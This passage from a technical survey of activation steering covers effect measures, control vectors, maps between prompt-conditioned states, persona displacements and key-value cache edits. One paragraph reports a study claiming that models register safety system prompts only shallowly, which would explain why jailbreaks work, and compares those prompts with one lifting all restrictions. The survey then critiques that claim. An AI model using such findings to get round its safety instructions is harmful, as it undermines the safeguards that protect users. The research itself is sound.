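$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,(m_{\text{edited}} - m_A)}{\operatorname{mean}\,(m_B - m_A)}.$$

A fraction of 0 means that the edit had no average effect, and 1 means that it reproduced the prompt's average effect. On both questions in the toy example, the full displacement scores 1 and the part along $(1, 0)$ scores one third. The same formula works for other behaviours, such as how often a model declines to answer. Che and Li calculate these fractions for both installation and removal, but only when the confidence interval for the natural contrast excludes zero. If the two prompts produce nearly the same behaviour, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction can take almost any value.

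An edit can score 1 and still transfer poorly on individual questions. Suppose the prompt raises the margin by 1.5 on each of two questions, while the edit raises one margin by 3 and leaves the other unchanged. The average changes match, so $\rho = 1$, but the edit didn't reproduce the prompt's effect on either question. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel, so an edit with large effects on individual questions can appear to have none.

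The denominator also varies between papers. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested function vectors on prompts whose worked examples had scrambled answers. Their denominator was the margin gained by replacing the final token's state, at the chosen layer and every later layer, with the state from the intact prompt. The function vector scored 0.54 for changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and 0.82 for English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model. Because the denominator comes from another intervention, an edit can score above 1, and a score of 0.82 is not directly comparable with 0.82 of the difference between two unedited prompts.

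### Comparing whole distributions

When an answer is longer than a word or has many possible forms, no single margin describes it. Researchers can then compare the probabilities of all the next tokens, or of all the candidate answers. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_z p(z) \log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If $p_B$ is the donor's distribution, the share of the KL gap that an edit closes is

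$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_B \,\|\, p_{\text{edited}})}{\mathrm{KL}(p_B \,\|\, p_A)}.$$

In persona experiments, Xu compared the distributions over ten tokens, giving every run the donor's text so far so that the positions matched. The median divergence from the donor was 3.05 without an edit. Inserting a state rebuilt from stored displacements lowered it to 2.84, closing about 7% of the gap, and inserting the donor's exact state at the same place lowered it to 2.64, closing about 13%. Since even the exact state left 87% of the gap open, most of the shortfall came from editing only one position at one layer.

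Huang and Liu instead use the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, and it can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69. They needed a score for experiments that copied a neuron's value between prompts, and defined progress towards the donor as

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{JS}(p_j^{\text{patched}}, p_j^{\text{donor}})}{\sum_j \mathrm{JS}(p_j^{\text{recipient}}, p_j^{\text{donor}})},$$

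where $j$ runs over the pairs of prompts. $F$ is 1 when every patched distribution equals the donor's, 0 when there is no overall progress, and negative when the patches move the distributions away from the donor.

These scores are not interchangeable, even with only two possible answers. The table shows them for the partial edit in the toy example, with prompt B as the donor, and for a more extreme case that Huang and Liu give as a warning.

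| Margin: recipient → edited (donor) | Fraction of margin contrast | Share of KL gap closed | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 → −0.5 (+0.5) | 33% | 55% | 0.53 |
| −4 → −3.5 (−2.5) | 33% | 50% | 0.44 |
| −16 → −4 (+8) | 50% | 75% | 0.07 |

None of the three edits flips the answer. In the last row, the edit covers half the distance in log odds, yet $F$ is close to zero. The model is almost certain of "No" at both −16 and −4, while the donor is almost certain of "Yes", so the JS divergence is near its maximum before and after the edit. The KL divergence is large before the edit because the recipient gives the donor's answer a probability of about one in nine million. Raising that probability to 2% removes most of the divergence.

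The sums in $F$ also give more weight to pairs whose distributions differ more. Pooling the first two rows gives 0.52, almost the first row's score, because the first row's original divergence is more than six times the second's. Concluding that a patch did little therefore requires the margins as well as a low $F$.

### When an internal readout moves but the answer does not

Some researchers measure an edit's effect inside the model, before it reaches the output. They might train a classifier on the model's internal states, or use a lens, which converts a middle-layer state into scores for words. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) tested whether changes in a lens readout predict changes in the answer.

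Each prompt gave Qwen3.6-27B a table that paired languages with symbols, then a short passage, and asked for the symbol of the passage's language. Mazaheri patched values from a donor prompt, whose passage was in a different language, into a recipient prompt. If the model then looked up the donor's language in the recipient's table, it would give a specific wrong symbol. That symbol appeared nowhere in the donor prompt, so the model could not have copied it from there.

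Patching the attention output at layer 39 clearly moved the lens readout towards the donor's language, but it newly produced the predicted symbol in only 1 of 80 pairs. Patching the residual stream at the same layer and positions, with the same donors, newly produced the predicted symbol in 29 of the 80.

Mazaheri compared patches of the residual stream, of the attention output and of a single attention head's part of that output. All three improved the rank of the donor's language in the readout by similar amounts, roughly a factor of 40 to 70. The residual-stream patch raised the margin of the predicted symbol over the other wrong symbols by 2.56, while the other two patches raised it by 0.44 and 0.35. Similar shifts in the readout therefore accompanied effects on the answer that differed by up to a factor of seven. A readout can show that information about the donor is present at some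 point in the model, but the size of the shift is a poor guide to how far the answer transfers.

### Controls

Adding any large enough vector may disturb a model's answers, so researchers compare the effect of a steering vector with that of random vectors of the same size. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used the average difference between the states of a fine-tuned model and those of its base model as the steering vector. Adding it to the base model raised the rate of "caving" (giving in to a misleading cue) from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer, while a random vector of the same expected length left it at 0.17–0.18. In Shi's comparison, random directions also had a noticeable effect. At a strength of 40, the chosen direction moved the log odds by 1.72 on average, ignoring sign, and two random directions moved them by 0.78 and 0.64. Over a third of the chosen direction's effect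 could therefore come from moving the states in an arbitrary direction.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors because a single one may be unrepresentative. For each, it subtracts the margin change that the random vector causes from the change that the steering vector causes. The main standardised effect varied only from 4.84 to 5.06 across the five vectors.

Comparison with random vectors is also an easy test to pass, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model uses. Shih and colleagues added comparison vectors from real states, including the function vector for another task, and scaled them all to the same length. In Llama, the correct function vector scored 0.82 and none of the alternatives exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the correct vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three of the vectors from real states scored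 0.61–0.67. The random control alone would have suggested that the Qwen vector was specific to its task.

A control edit needs to change the residual stream by as much as the original edit does. Huang and Liu note that two neurons with output weights of equal length can still make changes of different sizes, because the change also depends on the activation. For a fairer control, they edited another neuron in the same layer so that the resulting change was as large as the original edit's. Across the eighteen prompts, the original edit lowered the margin between 17 and 15 by 0.284 on average, while the control raised it by 0.074.

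A self-swap tests the software by recording a value and writing it back into the same run, which should change nothing. A large effect would point to an error in the code, such as writing to the wrong position. In Huang and Liu's experiments, the largest KL divergence after a self-swap was about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, compared with 0.022 for the edit that turned 17 into 15. Che and Li also check the value that an edit achieves, and report no result if it is too far from the one they requested.

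Held-out prompts show whether an edit works beyond the examples used to build it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* extracts its vectors from half the items and tests them on 120 others, although 45 of those have the same basic prompt, before the cue is added, as an item used for extraction. Shih and colleagues tested on 64 new prompts per model, but they had chosen the task, layer and strength because steering worked well there, so their results can show how steering works when it succeeds but not how often it succeeds. Results also depend on which items are held out. When Wu, Wang and colleagues changed the held-out request for each tool, the share of tool calls that switched varied by up to 19 percentage points.

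Flip counts need a correction for guessing. If a patch destroys the computation and the model picks at random among four symbols, it will give the donor's predicted symbol a quarter of the time. Comparing that rate with the unpatched run would make damage look like transfer, and Mazaheri reports six false positives from this mistake in one of the study's own runs. The corrected measure subtracts the average rate at which the model gives the other wrong symbols. Mazaheri also checks how often the patched model still gives the right answer, because a patch late in the network can replace the entire computation and carry over the donor's answer.

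Finally, the result can depend on which donor is paired with which recipient. On a second task, which involved tracking objects as they changed places, Mazaheri tested 42 model components with four random pairings. The effect was statistically significant for 21, 19, 15 and 23 components, and only 14 were significant every time. Most of the unstable results came from individual attention heads with very small effects, while the results for the residual stream and whole attention layers were stable.

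## What does changing the instruction do to the residual stream?

A single stored vector can reproduce only the part of a prompt's displacement that is the same for every question. To measure that part and find out what the rest does, Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave models many texts or images under two instructions, A and B. They then looked for one mathematical map that turns each state under A into the corresponding state under B.

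The map takes only the state under instruction A as input and has to be the same for all the stimuli (the texts or images). Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five kinds of map, from a constant shift to a small neural network, to see how complicated the map has to be.

### The experiment

Three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B) processed three sets of texts, and three vision-language models (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) processed three sets of images. Each set has two attributes that a prompt can ask about. One set contains 1,920 short stories, thirty for each combination of eight emotions and eight topics. The other sets contain passages in six writing styles, sentences with numbers, emotional images, photographs redrawn in artists' styles, and photographs with different numbers of people.

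The prompt pairs fall into six groups. These are the examples for the stories:

| Relation between the prompts | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Different attributes, both open | "What topic is this text about?" | "What emotion does this text express?" |
| Different attributes, both yes/no | "Is this about a career?" | "Does this text express joy?" |
| Same attribute, open to yes/no | "What emotion does this text express?" | "Does this text express joy?" |
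| Same attribute, both yes/no | "Does this text express joy?" | "Does this text express sadness?" |
| Unrelated to open | "What is the capital of France?" | "What emotion does this text express?" |
| Unrelated to yes/no | "What is the capital of France?" | "Does this text express joy?" |

Cheng and Kriegeskorte recorded the state at the last input token in every layer. They fitted each map on four fifths of the stimuli and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times so that every stimulus was tested once. Memorising the stimuli used for fitting therefore does not improve a flexible map's test score.

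The displacement grew almost steadily with depth in all six models. Its length rose from 1–10% of the length of the states in early layers to roughly 30–100% in the last layers. Switching from an unrelated question moved the states most, and switching from one emotion to another in a yes/no question moved them least.

The arrangement of the states also changed to fit the new task. Photographs with similar numbers of people had similar states when the prompt asked how many people were in the photograph, but not when it asked only whether there were any. This difference also grew with depth.

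### Five kinds of map

Think of the states under prompt A as a cloud of points, one for each stimulus, and the states under prompt B as a second cloud. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the centres of the two clouds, that is, the average states. All five maps have the form

$$f(h) = \mu_B + g(h - \mu_A).$$

They move the centre of the first cloud to the centre of the second, and differ only in what $g$ does to a state's deviation from the centre.

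| Map | $g(z)$, where $z = h - \mu_A$ | What it does to the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $z$ | Slides it without turning or reshaping it |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | $cQz$ | Also turns or mirrors it, and grows or shrinks it evenly |
| Rotation with scaling by axis | $DQz$ | Turns it, then stretches each coordinate by its own factor |
| Affine | $Mz$ | Stretches and shears it in any directions |
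| Nonlinear | $g_\theta(z)$ | Can also bend it |

Here $c$ is a positive number, $Q$ is a matrix that preserves lengths and angles, $D$ is a diagonal matrix and $M$ is any matrix. The nonlinear map $g_\theta$ is a network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

For translation, the formula reduces to $f(h) = h + (\mu_B - \mu_A) = h + \bar d$, which adds the average displacement at strength 1. A state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a translation has 4,096 adjustable values, while the matrix $M$ has nearly 17 million. Cheng and Kriegeskorte had only about 1,500 stories to fit $M$ on, so they used ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the matrix.

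### How much each map explains

The score for a map $f$ is the share of the squared displacement that it accounts for on the test stimuli:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_B(x_i) - f(h_A(x_i)) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_B(x_i) - h_A(x_i) \rVert^2}.$$

A map scores 0 if it leaves the states unchanged and 1 if it predicts every state under B exactly. A more complex map's contribution is its gain in score over the next simpler map.

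Translation explained the largest share, dominating in early layers and remaining substantial throughout. The richer maps added smaller amounts, mostly in the middle and late layers. Of these, the step to an affine map added the most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Scaling by axis and the nonlinear step added the least, about equally. This order held in all six groups of prompt pairs when results were averaged over models, datasets and layers.

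OPT-2.7B relied less on translation in its early layers than Llama 3 and Qwen3 did, which Cheng and Kriegeskorte interpret as a different strategy for encoding instructions. But OPT was also the only one of the three without instruction tuning, and it received its input in a plain question-and-answer template instead of a chat format. Either could explain the difference.

The small contribution of the nonlinear step is weaker evidence than it looks. A network with 512 hidden units cannot represent every affine map on states of several thousand numbers, so it may lose some of what the affine map captured while capturing something the affine map missed. Cheng and Kriegeskorte call the nonlinear share a lower bound.

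Translation's large share also needs care. On the stimuli used for fitting, its score works out to

$$R^2_{\text{translation}} = \frac{N\lVert \bar d\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert d(x_i)\rVert^2},$$

because the squared displacements split exactly into the average part and the remainders $r(x_i)$. Anything that moves all the states in the same way raises this score, whether or not it affects the answer. If prompt B's wording shifted every state by a large, irrelevant vector, translation would score close to 1.

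### Why a translation cannot regroup the stimuli

Adding the same vector $b$ to two states leaves the distance between them unchanged:

$$\lVert (h_1 + b) - (h_2 + b) \rVert = \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert.$$

If the career stories lie close together under the topic prompt, they will lie just as close together after any translation or rotation. Uniform scaling multiplies all distances by the same factor, so the closest pairs remain the closest. To bring the joyful stories together and move the career stories apart, a map has to stretch some directions more than others.

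This may involve only a small part of the displacement, as a toy example shows. Each state in the example has two numbers, the first depending on the topic and the second on the emotion.

| Story | State under A (topic) | State under B (emotion) | State under A after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career, joyful | (3, 1) | (11, 3) | (13, 1) |
| Career, sad | (3, −1) | (11, −3) | (13, −1) |
| Travel, joyful | (−3, 1) | (9, 3) | (7, 1) |
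| Travel, sad | (−3, −1) | (9, −3) | (7, −1) |

Under prompt A, the two career stories are 2 apart and the two joyful stories are 6 apart. Under prompt B, the career stories are 6 apart and the joyful stories are 2 apart. The average displacement from A to B is (10, 0), which explains 400/432, or 93%, of the squared displacement. Adding it to every story's position under prompt A leaves the distances between stories unchanged, so the regrouping lies entirely in the remaining 7%.

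The model could still answer correctly. If a later layer used only the sign of the second number, it would identify all four emotions correctly from the translated states. Regrouping makes the emotion more prominent, which may or may not be necessary in a real model.

In the six real models, scaling by axis brought the arrangement of the states somewhat closer to the one that B's task requires. The affine map brought it closer still, and the nonlinear map brought it closest. The nonlinear map improved on the affine map by less than the affine map improved on scaling by axis.

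Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found a similar result for numbers in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. They recorded the states of the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences for different tasks, such as counting apples or naming the number after two. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions in which the states varied for one task typically accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another. A translation does not change those directions, so it could not turn one task's states into the other's. Linear maps did much better. Correlations between matched components of two tasks' states were typically 0.80 to 0.90, though they were lower for odd versus even and for prime numbers. High correlations are fairly easy to get with nine numbers and five sentences per task, but the gap between the two measures is still large. It suggests that the model keeps the relations between numbers but represents them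 along different directions for each task.

### Changes that some measures cannot detect

Because a prompt can shift states without regrouping them, a measure that looks only at their arrangement can miss much of what the prompt does. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared the states of 17 models with and without a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's text. Their main measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA),

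$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where each row of $X$ and $Y$ is one token's state with the average state subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Subtracting the average removes any shift that all the tokens share. Rotation and uniform scaling don't affect the result either, so CKA ignores everything that the two simplest of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's maps can do.

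Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average CKA over 100 queries fell below 0.95. In the fourteen models of up to 14 billion parameters, instructions about the output format changed 44.5% of layers and persona instructions changed 50.3%, but safety instructions changed only 7.3%, about the same as near-empty prompts. Even so, a linear classifier could tell the kinds of prompt apart at every layer. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them, and suggest that this is why jailbreaks work.

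That conclusion does not follow from CKA. If a safety instruction moved every token's state by the same vector, CKA would stay at 1, a linear classifier would easily detect the instruction, and the answers might still change a great deal. Steering vectors change answers this way. Their finding that safety instructions and a prompt lifting all restrictions produced almost identical CKA profiles across layers (a correlation of 0.997) has the same problem, because two prompts that shifted the states in opposite directions could also produce identical profiles. They also computed CKA across the tokens of one query, whereas Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared different stimuli at one token. A safety instruction might therefore rearrange the states of tokens within a query without rearranging the states for different stimuli, or the reverse.

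### What the mapped states do to the answers

To test whether these changes affect behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the models under prompt A on stimuli not used for fitting. At one layer, they replaced the state at the last input token with its mapped version, $f(h_A(x))$, and let the model write up to 50 tokens. They scored the answers with keyword lists. An answer was relevant if it addressed B's question, for example by naming any emotion, and accurate if it named the right one.

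For comparison, the model's actual state under prompt B was also inserted. No fitted map could be expected to do better than this, although the rest of prompt A is still in place.

Translation alone moved the answers substantially towards B's question. Each richer map brought them closer to the answers produced with B's own state, and the largest difference was between translation and the richer maps. These results are averages over models and datasets for pairs of open questions about different attributes.

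Cheng and Kriegeskorte edited layer 22 of 28 in LLaVA-OneVision, with "Are there people in this image?" as prompt A and "How many people are in this image?" as prompt B. On four of seven example photographs, translation gave the same count as B's own state, turning "yes" into "two", "five", "four" and "one". A constant shift can therefore produce correct answers that differ between images, because the later layers can get the count from the state or from the image tokens, which the edit leaves in place. On the two photographs without people, the model still answered "no" after translation, whereas rotation with uniform scaling changed the answer to "0".

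The same kind of edit worked much less well when prompt A was "What is the capital of France?" Without the edit, the model answered "Paris" every time.

| B's own state | Translation | Rotation with uniform scaling | Affine | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | two | two | two | two |
| 0 | two | zero | 0 | 0 |
| zero | two | two | 0 | zero |
| five | two | five | five | five |
| four | two | four | four | four |
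| 10 | two | two | two | two |
| one | two | one | three | one |

Every translated answer is relevant, since it gives a number, but the number is always "two". The map produces the state $\mu_B + (h_A(x) - \mu_A)$, which is the average state under B plus this image's difference from the average under A. If the question about France leaves little information about people in the directions that later layers use for counting, the translated state is close to the average under B in those directions, which would explain why the model gives a typical count.

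The rotation recovers several of the right numbers, and its only information about the particular image comes from $h_A(x)$. The state under the question about France therefore probably contained some information about the number of people, in directions that the later layers do not use as a count. The affine map does better than the rotation on average, but here they have five matches each.

Qwen3-VL-8B needed a richer map than translation even to get from detecting people to counting them. In five examples, translation changed only the wording, to "Based on the image provided, yes, there are people in this image" or similar. Rotation with uniform scaling produced the count in two of the five, scaling by axis in three, and the affine map in all five.

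Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that an affine map approximates the effect of these prompts well. That seems a fair description of the states, but the test does not establish how the model follows an instruction. The map has millions of parameters fitted to states that the model produced under B, so it could extract the emotion from a state under A and place it where the model would have represented it under B. Success would then show that the information was available under A, but not that the model itself gets from one state to the other by an affine step, since a real prompt acts through attention at many layers and positions.

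The prompts were also short questions without worked examples. The keyword lists do not measure whether the rest of an answer reads as it would under B.

### What this means for a constant steering vector

Most steering methods add one vector, so they are translations, the simplest of the five maps. Increasing the strength moves all the states further in the same direction without changing their positions relative to one another. If an answer depends on regrouping the stimuli, the later layers have to regroup them, whatever the steering strength.

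How well the average displacement represents the individual ones also matters. If all the displacements have the same length, the share that translation explains equals the average cosine similarity between pairs of them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that, across 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, vectors steered Llama 2 7B Chat more reliably when the displacements behind them pointed in similar directions. Those displacements came from contrasting positive and negative examples of a behaviour, so the finding may not fully apply to changes of instruction. The thesis attributes steering failures to the constant shift being too simple to capture many behaviours.

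A translation may also fit one kind of text better than another. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps for Llama 3 on the emotional stories and applied them to the passages in different writing styles. In the deeper layers, translation explained much less than it did when fitted on those passages. Fitting on the passages and applying the maps to the stories worked better. Rewording prompt B made little difference for Llama 3 outside the earliest layers, while in LLaVA-OneVision the maps carried over well to the reworded prompt only in the deeper layers.

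Heyman and Vandeputte state that a constant vector can reproduce a prompt's effect throughout an answer only if the displacement lies along one direction and has the same length at every token. The uneven displacements they measured for sycophancy violate the second condition. Their experiments with formatting instructions show how much this reduces compliance. For each type of instruction, they trained an edit at one layer to make the required answers more likely, then used a script to measure the percentage of answers that complied.

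| Model | No instruction or edit | Constant vector | Strength set by the state | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 11.9 | 11.6 | 62.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 10.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 19.0 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 13.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 |

Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the overall strength at 1 in these tests, so a tuned constant vector might do better. Constant vectors at every layer did much better, reaching 36.9% to 69.2%. Some instructions also contain details, such as how many sections to write, that no single vector for their type could supply.

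Letting the strength depend on the state takes the edit out of the translation class. Wherever $w^\top h + b$ is positive, Heyman and Vandeputte's edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha(w^\top h + b)z = (I + \alpha z w^\top)h + \alpha b z,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a state unchanged. This is an affine map, though a very restricted one, since it can only move states along $z$. Unlike a constant vector, it can change the distances between them.

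For several of the formatting instructions, training the edit to match the prompt's states barely reduced the mismatch, which suggests that the shifts these instructions cause do not lie along one direction. Training the edit on the answers worked better in most cases, so it could often produce the required format without reproducing the prompt's states.

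## Can a stored displacement replace the text of the prompt?

Cheng and Kriegeskorte's mapped states could move a model from one question to another, but the first prompt stayed in the context. It would be more useful to store a displacement once and delete the text that caused it, such as a paragraph describing a persona. Xu tested this on role prompts of the form "As X, do Y", first with the persona text in place and then without it.

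### Adding a persona effect to a task effect

For each pair of a persona X and a task Y, Xu runs four prompts and records the state at the same layer and position in each.

| | Neutral task | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | $h_{BB}$ | $h_{BY}$ |
| Persona X | $h_{XB}$ | $h_{XY}$ |

The neutral persona is "a thoughtful person", and the neutral task is advising someone who faces a difficult decision. The persona effect, the task effect and their combined effect are

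$$\Delta_X = h_{XB} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{BY} - h_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_{XY} = h_{XY} - h_{BB}.$$

The interaction is the part of the combined effect that the two separate effects do not explain:

$$\mathrm{Inter} = \Delta_{XY} - \Delta_X - \Delta_Y.$$

If persona and task did not interact, the Karl Marx persona would shift the state by the same vector whether the model was giving advice or writing a haiku. As a toy example, let $h_{BB} = (0, 0)$, $h_{XB} = (2, 0)$, $h_{BY} = (0, 3)$ and $h_{XY} = (2, 4)$. Adding the two separate effects to the baseline gives a prediction of $(2, 3)$ for $h_{XY}$. The interaction is the difference between the actual state and this prediction, $(0, 1)$.

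Xu then ran the model on the full role prompt and replaced one state with the sum $h_{BB} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$. The KL divergence from the unedited run over the next ten tokens measures the damage. A small grid combined four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks (commenting on universal basic income, writing a haiku about Monday mornings and recommending a book). These are the median divergences in Gemma 2 2B:

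| Position of the edit | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 |
| First generated token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Second generated token | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 |

At layer 18, the figure for the last prompt token was 1.371. Values at that position were also low in two Qwen models, at 0.022 and 0.031 in an early layer and 0.065 and 0.074 in a later one. A larger grid paired six tasks with eight occupations, each described in detail. Its median in Gemma was 0.072 at layer 10 and 0.229 at layer 14. If such sums worked in general, eight persona effects and six task effects would cover all 48 combinations.

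The sum $\Delta_X + \Delta_Y$ did well even though the interaction was large. At layer 14 in the small grid, the median cosine similarity between the sum and the combined effect $\Delta_{XY}$ was 0.874 at the last prompt token, which means the interaction was at least 49% as long as the combined effect. Xu suggests that the rescaling step before the next layer may absorb part of the error, but did not test this.

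Another possible reason is that the persona and the task are still in the prompt, so the layers above the edit can read them again through attention. About 20 of Gemma's 26 layers can still do this after an edit at layer 6, compared with about eight after an edit at layer 18, which fits the rise in divergence with depth. If so, a state with the persona left out might do almost as well as the sum.

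### Subtracting the persona changes almost nothing

Xu included such a state in a test with longer outputs. Gemma generated 80 tokens for each of the eight occupations on three review tasks, such as reviewing a software design. Xu had chosen marker words for each persona in advance, for example "redundancy" for the engineer and "symptoms" for the doctor, and counted the outputs that contained at least one of them. Both edits were made at the last prompt token in layer 14.

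| Condition | Outputs with a marker, of 24 | Different markers per output |
|---|---|---|
| Full role prompt, no edit | 16 | 1.21 |
| State replaced by the sum | 14 | 0.92 |
| Persona effect subtracted from the state | 15 | 0.96 |
| Task alone, no persona text | 1 | 0.08 |

Only deleting the text removed the markers. Adding the sum left nearly all of them in place, but so did subtracting the persona effect, so the state at that position was not what kept them in the output. The first two rows alone are therefore not enough to show that the sum carries the persona.

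The result also means that the low divergences show only that the sum is a harmless replacement when the rest of the prompt is intact. To replace the prompt, the sum would have to produce the persona's answers in a run that has no other source for them.

### Removing the persona text

Xu ran that test on 24 combinations with the long descriptions. The recipient's prompt was "As a thoughtful person" followed by the task, and the target was the model's output under the full description. Inserting the stored sum at the last prompt token in layer 14 lowered the median KL divergence from the target only from 3.05 to 2.84, about 7% of the gap. Inserting the true state there closed about 13%.

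The stored sum did about half as well as the true state, so the interaction mattered more here than it had when the prompt text was present. But eliminating the error from omitting the interaction would have gained only six or seven percentage points.

If the gap were the same at each of the ten tokens, an edit that corrected the first token perfectly and did nothing for the others would close 10% of it. The 13% result is about what one would expect from an edit whose effect fades quickly, though Xu doesn't give the divergence token by token.

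Inserting the sum at more layers did not help.

| Layers edited at the last prompt token | Median KL to the target |
|---|---|
| 14 | 2.84 |
| 10, 12, 14 | 2.81 |
| 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 2.82 |
| 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 | 3.04 |
| 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 | 3.01 |

Xu's explanation is that fixing the state at many layers stops the model from carrying the persona forward in its usual way. The order of the layers may be a better explanation. Each replacement discards the earlier ones' changes to the state at that position, so only the last one affects the first generated token. This is consistent with the results, since the sets ending at layer 14 or 18 gave 2.81 to 2.84 and the two ending at layer 22 gave 3.01 and 3.04. The sum was also a poorer substitute for the true state at deeper layers. The earlier replacements could still influence later tokens through the key-value cache,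 but they changed the cache at only one of the prompt's many positions.

### Later tokens keep reading the prompt

An edit at layer 14 changes the cached keys and values only at the edited position in layers above 14. The rest of the cache, which later tokens also attend to, still comes from the recipient's prompt, which described a thoughtful person in Xu's test.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, measured how much a model depends on this continued access. Their system prompts gave Qwen3-4B a trait, such as loving ravens and thinking about them constantly. The model then continued lists of three-digit numbers, and the trait slightly changed which digits it wrote compared with a run under "You are a helpful assistant". When Kim and Choi stopped the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt, 84% of the trait's excess shift disappeared.

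A large drop was expected, because answer tokens can get information about the system prompt only by attending to the prompt or, indirectly, from the answer so far. The experiment rules out that the trait persists mainly because of the numbers already written. But blocking the whole prompt also hides the question, the format instructions and the last prompt token, where Xu made the edits. The 84% therefore can't show whether the model was using the sentence about ravens or a summary of it stored later in the prompt.

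Kim and Choi's narrower tests suggest that the model uses information from both the trait word and other positions. Hiding only the trait word left 55% of the signal identifying the particular trait and 72% of the signal for its general meaning, while hiding a random token left 94% and 97%. Eight attention heads in the middle layers also copied information about the trait to the question's positions. Replacing their output there with values from the neutral run left 43% of the trait's effect on the logit of the trait's name. In a related test, blocking any single route from the prompt to the answer left 91–100% of the trait's effect, but blocking all of them left 19%.

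This redundancy would explain why Xu's subtraction at one position had so little effect. The evidence comes from number lists, though, and a persona that shapes whole paragraphs may influence the model through different routes.

Stored states from earlier in a conversation can also affect a model's answers. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) tested this on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had adopted a persona called Aura. Editing only the cached keys and values of the assistant's past tokens at layers 32 to 47, with the text unchanged, lowered the score for how strongly the model showed the persona from 5.5 to 2.1. The paper describes this as a preliminary result from a small experiment.

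In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) pushed the residual stream towards a persona at layer 24 or 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. By the next token, the state at that layer had moved back by almost exactly the size of the push. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a restoring force in the model, but the architecture would produce it anyway. A token's state at a given layer depends on earlier tokens only through their states at lower layers, which the push did not change. The push could therefore affect the next token's state at that layer only by changing which token the model wrote.

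### Storing the cache instead

A stored copy of the cache can replace the text of the prompt, because once the model has processed the prompt, it keeps using the cache and doesn't have to process the text again. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with six models, once using the cache and once reprocessing all the text at every step, and the outputs were identical.

A prompt's key-value cache is much larger than a stored displacement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the keys and values for one token come to 65,536 numbers across the 32 layers, so a 50-token persona prompt takes up about 3.3 million, compared with 4,096 for a displacement at one layer.

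Sun and colleagues tested whether one persona's cache could override the text of another persona's prompt. The recipient's system prompt described a terse emergency-room nurse, and the donor's described Priya, an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. Both got the same message about a dead sourdough starter. At every step of generation, they overwrote the recipient's cache with the donor's, and then they counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "oh no".

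| Layers overwritten | Priya's phrases per 100 words | Distinct words as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 24.8 | 0.65 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 |

Overwriting layers 1 to 8 produced essentially none of her phrases. Overwriting every layer also made the text repetitive ("three months, three months, three months").

The recipient took on Priya's persona despite the nurse's prompt, but the donor's cache also held the words the donor run had already written as Priya. The recipient may have just been continuing her text. To check, Sun and colleagues ran both prompts on identical text and exchanged the caches. The recipient's state at layer 28 still moved towards Priya, so the copied text was not the whole cause of the internal shift. They did not show that the phrases also had another cause. The main comparison also used only one pair of personas and ten samples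 of up to 50 tokens per condition.

Partial or approximate copies are less reliable. For example, Huang and Liu exchanged the cache at two layers, which moved about 68% of a margin difference but did not transfer the answer.

*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports a worse result for Qwen2.5-1.5B answering questions about a passage. When keys in the model's cache were replaced with the most similar keys it had produced in other contexts, it answered none of 200 questions correctly, even though the substitutes had a cosine similarity of 0.826 with the originals. It answered 66.5% correctly with its own keys, and 18% when the answer was blanked out of the passage. Attention depends on which keys match a query best, so a small error in a key can direct attention to the wrong tokens. A cache averaged over many prompts might fail for the same reason.

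### When one state is enough

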